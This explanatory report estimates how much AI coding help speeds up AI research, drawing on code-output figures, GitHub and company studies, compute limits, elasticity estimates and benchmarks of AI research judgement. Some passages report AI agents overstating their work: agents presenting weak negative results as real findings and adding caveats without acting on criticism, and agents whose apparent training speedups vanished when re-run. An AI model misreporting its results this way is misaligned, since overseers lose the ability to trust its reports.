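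The estimate depends much more on β. If coding used to take a third of the job instead of half, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2, and if it took 70%, the formula gives 4.3. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says that a fuller analysis should vary it. Assuming that AI helps only with code lowers the estimate. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

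### How much of the new code counts

AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, so the extra lines may be worth less on average. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up on important code is the cube root of the speed-up on routine code. If routine code used to take half of all coding time, an eightfold rise in total code means that people write routine code about 23 times faster and important code 2.8 times faster. Researcher uplift is then about 2.5. Varying routine code's share of coding time from 30% to 90% gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66.

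AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa compared finished tasks from METR's 2025 trial by the ten developers who had worked both with and without AI. Tasks where AI was allowed added 1.83 times as many lines as tasks where it wasn't, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers researcher uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

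The 1.83 figure comes from early-2025 models, and Kwa calls it "sketchy". He doubts that longer code explains more than about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and he has heard that newer models aren't much wordier. If so, most of the later rise to eightfold is a real increase. But people who produce code too fast to read it may stop noticing when it gets longer.

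The range of 1.84 to 2.08 still depends on the assumption that the remaining code is worth writing. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. Kwa argues that such work can't be entirely worthless. If AI cuts a 25-hour job to one hour, and people choose it over an hour of ordinary work, the job should be worth at least as much as that hour. Each of the 25 hours it would take by hand should then be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of ordinary work.

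That argument fails if people spend their time badly. Coding with AI can be fun, and some staff may do more of it than the research needs. Their output would rise, and under Kwa's formulas that rise would count as evidence that the code was valuable.

Others at METR think Kwa concludes too much from a single number. Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, finds a twofold uplift plausible but gives these problems more weight. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real code output has risen closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also has more doubts about who counts as a contributor.

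Kwa's best guess for the uplift is about 2.5. With half of the job spent on coding, an uplift of 2 requires four times as much useful code, so half of the eightfold increase could be padding and he would still be right that the uplift is at least 2. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much is padding, so the code figure fits an uplift of 1.5 as well as one of around 2. Neither uplift would raise research speed by the same factor, because research also needs compute.

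### From code to finished software

Researchers can use public records of software development to follow extra code through to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared their output over the following 30 weeks. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

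| Output | What it is | Increase with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines added or changed | 17.3-fold |
| Commits | Saved sets of related changes | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | Packages of changes for review | 2.5-fold |
| Repositories | Separate projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | Versions packaged for users | 1.3-fold |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Wordier code could explain part of the increase in lines of code, but not the increase in commits or releases. The average number of lines per commit didn't fall, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller commits. A burst of enthusiasm around the time of adoption probably doesn't explain the results either. When the researchers applied the same method to GitHub's paid subscription, which had no AI features, the initial jump in activity soon disappeared.

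For these developers, Kwa's simple formula would convert a 17.3-fold increase in lines of code into an uplift of 4.2, far more than the increase in releases. This isn't a clean test of his method, because nobody knows how much of their time these developers spent coding, and a release counts once whether it contains a small fix or months of work. But the gap supports Rush's caution about drawing firm conclusions from lines alone.

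The averages also give a developer who rarely codes as much weight as one who codes all day. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like the engineers at an AI company.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks in human work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, half of Kwa's minimum. The two estimates needn't conflict. Kwa's elasticity is between code and the rest of a researcher's job, and he lets people shift time between the two, while Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed.

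Their estimate also comes only from autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code. Under their model, even unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by just 59%. Supervised agents raised it by 187%, apparently because they also help at later stages. Bottlenecks that limited one generation of tools may therefore limit the next one less.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more use of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them.

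### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

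Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold gain from AI. Two stricter methods found average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But these methods don't count company-wide growth as an effect of AI, so their estimates may be too low if AI caused much of that growth.

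The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He et al. take this as evidence that developers didn't game the target, but say their checks don't show what the added code was worth.

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which suggests no sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

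He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Even there, the gain depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. The imaginary laboratory would have both short new experiment scripts and a training system built up over years, and its eightfold average wouldn't show which had gained.

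## Compute and experiment time as limits on research speed

Suppose staff at the imaginary laboratory now do 2.83 times as much research work as before, which is Kwa's simplest estimate for an eightfold rise in code. They have more ideas ready to test but no more chips. If the chips were already busy, the extra experiments wait in a queue. Each experiment also takes as long to run as before.

Total compute and the length of an experiment cycle limit research speed separately. Total compute determines how many experiments of a given size the laboratory can run in a month. The length of a cycle, from researchers' decision to test something to a result they can act on, determines how often they can use one test's results to design the next.

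A laboratory might run 10 experiments at a time, each on a tenth of its chips for a week. If it doubles its chips, it can run 20 experiments a week, but all 20 results arrive together. If it instead halves the time each experiment takes on the same chips, it also runs 20 a week, but the second 10 can build on the first 10. For this reason, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does not treat compute that allows more experiments at once as interchangeable with compute that makes each experiment faster.

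Amdahl's law applies to the research cycle too. Suppose a test takes three days of coding, five days of training and two days of interpretation. Coding eight times faster cuts the cycle from ten days to 7.4, so one line of work advances 1.36 times as fast. However fast the other steps become, the five days of training limit the gain to a factor of two. Researchers can work on other projects while they wait, but that doesn't help when their next idea depends on the pending result. The laboratory can finish a run sooner by spreading it over more chips, but it must take those chips from other experiments.

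The largest training runs take months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A laboratory could finish between two and four runs of that length a year, one after another, however quickly its staff worked. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

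### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimated the 90% figure for experiments at OpenAI in 2024, starting from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute for 2024 and $5 billion for research and development altogether. It estimated that the final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, or 10% of that total.

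The other 90% includes generating artificial training data, basic research and training models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments in the narrow sense. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year are a forecast.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often.

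The large share of spending that goes to experiments shows that these companies find them valuable, but not how much the companies would lose by running fewer. A company could be buying many experiments that each add little.

AI agents now use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it has reached 10%, and most research compute still goes to other work. Outsiders can't tell how large the share is now, because OpenAI reported only its growth, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research.

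OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that compute is a "gating factor" for progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, though that total includes compute for serving customers.

### From researcher uplift to research speed

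Kwa converts his estimates with a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Labour and compute are both multiples of their starting levels. The exponents are elasticities, and the 0.55 for labour is close to the 0.5 in the earlier table.

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's range for the uplift after the adjustment for wordier code, 1.84 to 2.08, makes research 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa thinks this gap between uplift and research speed is probably why Anthropic can put its overall acceleration well below a factor of two while he puts its researcher uplift above two.

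The formula also implies that if the laboratory moves 30% of its experimental compute to agents and labour stays the same, research slows by about 15%. The agents would have to raise labour by about a third to offset this.

More chips speed up research without any help from AI. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by itself makes research about 1.6 times as fast. If a laboratory tripled its compute while its uplift rose to 2.83, its research would be 2.9 times as fast, but AI would account for a factor of only 1.77. In another of his cases, compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.52, and research becomes 5.1 times as fast, although AI help would only just have doubled its speed.

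Nobody has measured the exponents well. Economists often infer them from spending, because a company that divides its budget sensibly buys each input until another dollar spent on either would add the same amount of research. In a competitive market, an input's exponent then equals its share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59–75% of research spending at leading companies, which suggests a compute exponent of about 0.67, well above Greenblatt's 0.45. If companies can't buy as many chips as they want at the going price, this method would understate how much compute matters.

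*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a laboratory should advance, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed (an exponent of 0.5). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human thinking in research, but leaves shortages of experimental compute to future work.

The table shows how much this choice matters. It assumes that the two exponents add up to one and that compute stays fixed.

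| Compute exponent | Research speed at an uplift of 1.84 | At 2.08 | At 2.83 | Uplift needed to double research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.41 | about 8 |

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of exactly 1, so a laboratory could speed up research without limit by adding labour. If the true value is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed stock of chips eventually caps research speed. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and more thinking can make up for missing experiments.

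Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies had behaved. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. Over that period compute became far cheaper relative to staff. If chips can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted

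ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. It came out at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

Their second version accounts for the growth of the models. An experiment that was large enough to be informative about a 2020 model may be too small to tell researchers much about a 2024 one. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it allows. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

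The next table applies a range of elasticities to the imaginary laboratory, starting from Greenblatt's weights. The first version holds compute fixed, and the second holds the number of experiments fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double research speed | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Impossible | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 11 | 2.2 |
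| 1 | 1.77 | 3.5 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.92 | 3.0 | No limit |

At today's levels of uplift, it makes little difference whether the elasticity is 1 or 2.58. The elasticity matters more as AI labour becomes plentiful, and just below 1, small changes in it greatly alter the ceiling on research speed. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Compute would still limit progress in that case, but the laboratory would be far from reaching that limit.

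Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data which of their two answers is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would leave both estimates of σ unchanged, but a ratio that changed over the years could bias them. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation, so the estimate of σ reflects only how staff numbers changed.

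The first estimate fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but this moved the estimate from above 1 to below it. Even so, 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell the two apart. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

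### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ in whether experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. If a test on a small model reliably shows what will help a large one, a lab can try many more ideas on the same chips.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace to particular inventions the 22,000-fold gain in language models' algorithmic efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced a small modern language model's newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components accounted for less than a twofold gain, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

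Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes using two designs: the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing sequences such as text, and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that switching to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

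They found one other change that mattered more at large scale, a new rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, which contributed a factor of 3.7. They could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

A small experiment can badly understate the value of a method. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better, so a laboratory that tested ideas only at small scale would discard them. Small tests work better for the many modest improvements whose value hardly changes with scale. A laboratory short of chips could keep finding these improvements and still miss a change as important as the Transformer.

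The result also suggests that research effort isn't the only thing that raises algorithmic efficiency. After the Transformer was invented, its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as companies trained larger models, even without further research. If some of the measured yearly growth in efficiency comes from bigger training runs, AI help for researchers will speed up that growth less than assumed in the earlier table.

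These findings all depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was tiny by 2023 standards, and small errors in the fitted curves could substantially change the estimate of 350. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't experiment with training data or study inventions made after 2023, so their work doesn't show whether recent methods for training reasoning models behave the same way.

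### Getting more research from the same chips

People who doubt that compute will hold research back expect the laboratory to change its experiments. Better researchers, human or AI, might learn more from the same amount of compute.

Laboratories limited by compute could run smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a laboratory that can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the full size can do 1,000 tests with the compute of one full-size run. But laboratories already extrapolate from small runs, so AI would loosen the limit only by making extrapolation more reliable than it is now. That is hardest for methods whose benefits appear only at scale.

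A laboratory could also choose better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn designed a benchmark to measure this skill. A model designs experiments for eight AI research problems and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always the same one, does the programming. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best of them. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

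Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. If the same gain applied to every experiment at the imaginary laboratory, it would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips, and research would be 1.45 times as fast according to Greenblatt's exponent.

That reading would be optimistic, because the problems need only one chip and give quick, clear scores, which frontier research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. The multiplier also measures only how soon a model matches the expert's score. It has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models'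 final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

Choosing experiments well also takes compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 do much more thinking between experiments. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval includes no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%. More thinking might also let a model predict a result well enough to skip the experiment. On 1,173 past experiments, the best models closed about half of the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows.

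Fewer bugs would also save chip time. Denain and Wu list failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs among the reasons experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs. Claude's fix for the crashing training jobs at Anthropic probably saved chip time as well as the engineer's time. If better code raised the share of time that chips at the imaginary laboratory did useful work from 40% to 60%, the effect would be the same as having 50% more chips, and research would go about 20% faster. This gain is limited because chips can't do useful work more than 100% of the time.

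Research can also reduce the compute each run needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them, faster. AI is already doing some work of this kind. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol found several ways to serve customers on fewer chips, though that helps research only if the company gives the spare chips to its researchers.

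How much it helps to reduce the compute needed for each run again depends on how large experiments have to be. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. But it will probably also use the improvement to train a more capable model with its full compute budget. If useful tests must use nearly that much compute, the laboratory can run no more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu assume that tests must be this large in their second version, which is a large part of why they and Forethought can disagree.

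### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data, and propose running experiments on AI research itself.

One proposal is to randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and measure how much each achieves. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most chips to the people and projects they expect most from, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of compute with that of talent. Researchers given four times as much compute as others should make about 1.9 times as much progress if the exponent on compute is 0.45, and about 2.5 times as much if it is 0.67.

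This would measure the exponent but not the elasticity of substitution. To measure the elasticity, the experiment would also have to vary labour, for example by giving half the people in each group much better AI help. The help should make a bigger proportional difference to people with large compute budgets if labour and compute are complements, and to people with small budgets if they are substitutes.

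Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have since done this for a few older methods at small scales. A third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms by controlling both in the same experiment, which isn't possible in studies of published models.

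Researchers running these experiments would need an agreed way to score progress, and a trial lasting a few weeks would favour ideas that produce results quickly. The findings might also not hold for budgets far larger than any in the trial. It is hardest to test whether small experiments predict what happens at the largest scale, because the only direct check is to train a model at that scale. Few organisations have the chips for that, and those that do could also randomise compute among their own teams.

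## Checking results, choosing directions and running out of easy gains

A laboratory with enough chips to run every experiment its staff propose would still have to decide which results to believe and what to try next. AI has made writing code and running experiments much faster. If checking results and choosing directions don't speed up as well, the laboratory will collect results faster than it can use them.

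### Checking has a limited capacity

Reviewers read new code before it joins the shared codebase. Researchers repeat promising experiments in case the result was luck, and when a change works on small models, they test it again at larger scale. Each kind of check can cover only a limited amount of work in a week.

Suppose an engineer at the imaginary laboratory used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' code. If everyone now merges eight times as much, reading all of it with the same care would take 40 hours, the whole working week. The laboratory must either merge code more slowly or let people read less of it. Human review became a bottleneck in this way at Anthropic, which now has Claude read proposed changes before they merge.

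The company estimates that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human checking. But if the company produces eight times as much code with bugs at the old rate, and the reviewer catches a third of the bugs that people miss, 5.3 times as many bugs as before would get through. To keep that number from rising, the reviewer would have to catch seven-eighths of the bugs that people miss, and people would have to keep reviewing code as carefully as before.

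Experiments are harder to check than code because their results vary by chance. Suppose a measurement is typically off by 1% (one standard deviation), and a researcher tests 20 changes that make no difference. On average, the best of them will look about 1.9% better, and the best of 100 such changes will look 2.5% better. A laboratory that tests more ideas therefore needs stricter checks, or it will adopt more changes that do nothing. Repeating an experiment eight times and averaging the results makes the typical error 2.8 times smaller but takes eight times the compute.

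Current models are not good at telling real improvements from random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the most successful human experts on their benchmark began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. When METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs.

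Tests at larger scale take the most time and compute. According to METR, a company may not know whether a new training method works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on compute. Such tests can also take up most of an academic project's time and compute. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which an agent looked for better neural network designs. The typical experiment took about two and a half hours, but large validation runs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, used most of the chip time. Training and waiting for chips took up about 90% of the ten weeks, so an infinitely fast agent would have finished only a week sooner.

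When a laboratory can't check every result, its choice of which ones to check matters more. Suppose the imaginary laboratory can run ten large tests a quarter, and three in ten promising changes work at scale. Its researchers used to propose ten promising changes a quarter and now propose 28. Testing ten of those at random would still find about three that work, while a perfect choice of ten would find about eight.

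### How well AI makes research decisions

Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's next step had sent the work off course. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

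Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The models were compared only against moves that had turned out badly, so a model with the same judgement as the researchers would probably win most of the time. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those comparisons.

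Suppose every research decision is either a detour or a strong move, and a model wins 64% of comparisons against detours and 20% against strong moves. The model would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours, and a researcher who went wrong that often would be unusually bad at the job.

The test is better evidence that models are improving, because every model faced the same moments. The rise of 13 percentage points is about twice the standard error for samples of this size, so it probably isn't luck. The results on strong moves also make it less likely that the judge preferred suggestions from AI. But the models chose only the next step, after a person had decided what to investigate.

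In another project, published in April 2026, Anthropic let Claude agents design all of the experiments. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured their success as

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, recovering half the gap would mean reaching 70%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

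The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people, assuming 40-hour weeks. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always find out whether a change had helped. The agents nearly closed the gap in the small test, but Anthropic had to try the method on production-scale models to learn whether it was useful there, and the result didn't transfer cleanly.

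In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that had no ready-made score. They took the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

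They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

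AI reviewers read the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text and continuing the same research. Better automated reviewers wouldn't fix this, because the agents weren't acting on the criticism they already had.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Anonymous peer review would avoid this bias but is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They haven't yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

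OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the rejected papers, because the intern is given well-defined tasks, whereas the agents had to work out for themselves what would count as an answer.

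OpenAI's agents still need help with shorter tasks. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks and counts a brief hint the same as a major rescue. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

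Agents may also lack original ideas, though the evidence for this is limited. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 AI solutions to their benchmark. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything on these problems either. They tuned standard recipes in 20% of their solutions, combined known methods in 72%, and modified a known method in 8%. A research field also needs occasional new ideas, and 40 hours of chip time per attempt is too little to show whether AI could produce them.

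### Why an early burst can fade

Tuning and combining known methods can bring large gains at first and then stop working. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps a person pick apples. The robot is fast and cheap, but it can only reach the lower branches. The person is slower and can reach the whole tree. Each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm, and the share still on the tree is

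λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples they can reach. The expression before the plus sign covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the expression after it covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose 100 improvements are possible and agents can find 40 of them. If a laboratory spends a month's research budget on people, it finds about a tenth of all remaining improvements (r_H = 0.1). If it spends the same budget on agents, it finds about 63% of the remaining improvements that agents can find (r_A = 1). The table shows how many improvements the laboratory finds if it spends its budget on only people or only agents.

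| Months of budget spent | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 25.9 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| 12 | 69.9 | 40.0 |

In the first month, agents find 2.7 times as many improvements as people would. That figure greatly overstates any lasting speed-up, because the agents find only nine more improvements in the second month and three in the third. For the same reason, running an agent twice doesn't double the benefit.

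The laboratory does best if it switches from agents to people when an extra dollar spent on either would find the same number of improvements. In this example, it should switch after 1.8 months, when the agents have found 33 improvements. People alone would have needed 4.1 months to find that many, so the agents save 2.3 months. After the switch, people find about a tenth of the remaining improvements each month, the same rate as before the laboratory had agents. Progress that used to take a year now takes 9.7 months, but the laboratory saves no more time until it gets a better agent.

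A better agent can find improvements that earlier agents couldn't, which starts another burst of progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect that overall progress will probably still look smooth, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new easy improvements for agents. As long as each new model extends what agents can do far enough, a series of bursts would speed up research as much as a permanent boost. The total speedup then depends on how quickly agents' abilities grow and how many improvements are just beyond their current abilities, and we can't infer either from the size of one burst.

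Some real cases look like easy gains. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but they were mostly adjustments to settings. By comparison, people working on a similar program invented Muon, a new method for updating a model's parameters, which cut training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

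The apple-picking model can't predict where agents will stall, because it defines an easy improvement as anything an agent can find. Even estimates of what agents have already achieved are imprecise. Cunningham and Shetty say in one place that, as of March 2026, agents could contribute about a week's worth of professional work to a well-studied problem, and in another that they could contribute around a month's worth. Their model also leaves out the help AI gives people and any shortage of compute for experiments.

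### What an agent's improvements are worth

In the table above, people catch up with the agents after about five months of spending. METR measures this crossing point on real problems and calls it the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, and the agent is better value only below that budget. The budget includes chips as well as wages or model use.

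METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a model estimate how many hours went into each record. It concluded that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so contestants weren't running out of improvements.

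METR then gave six models the record-setting program from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to run, and let each spend up to $10,000. It re-ran their solutions many times to check the claimed gains and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At the rate METR estimated for people, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the whole contest.

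These figures depend heavily on what METR assumes about the cost of human work, which it calls highly uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

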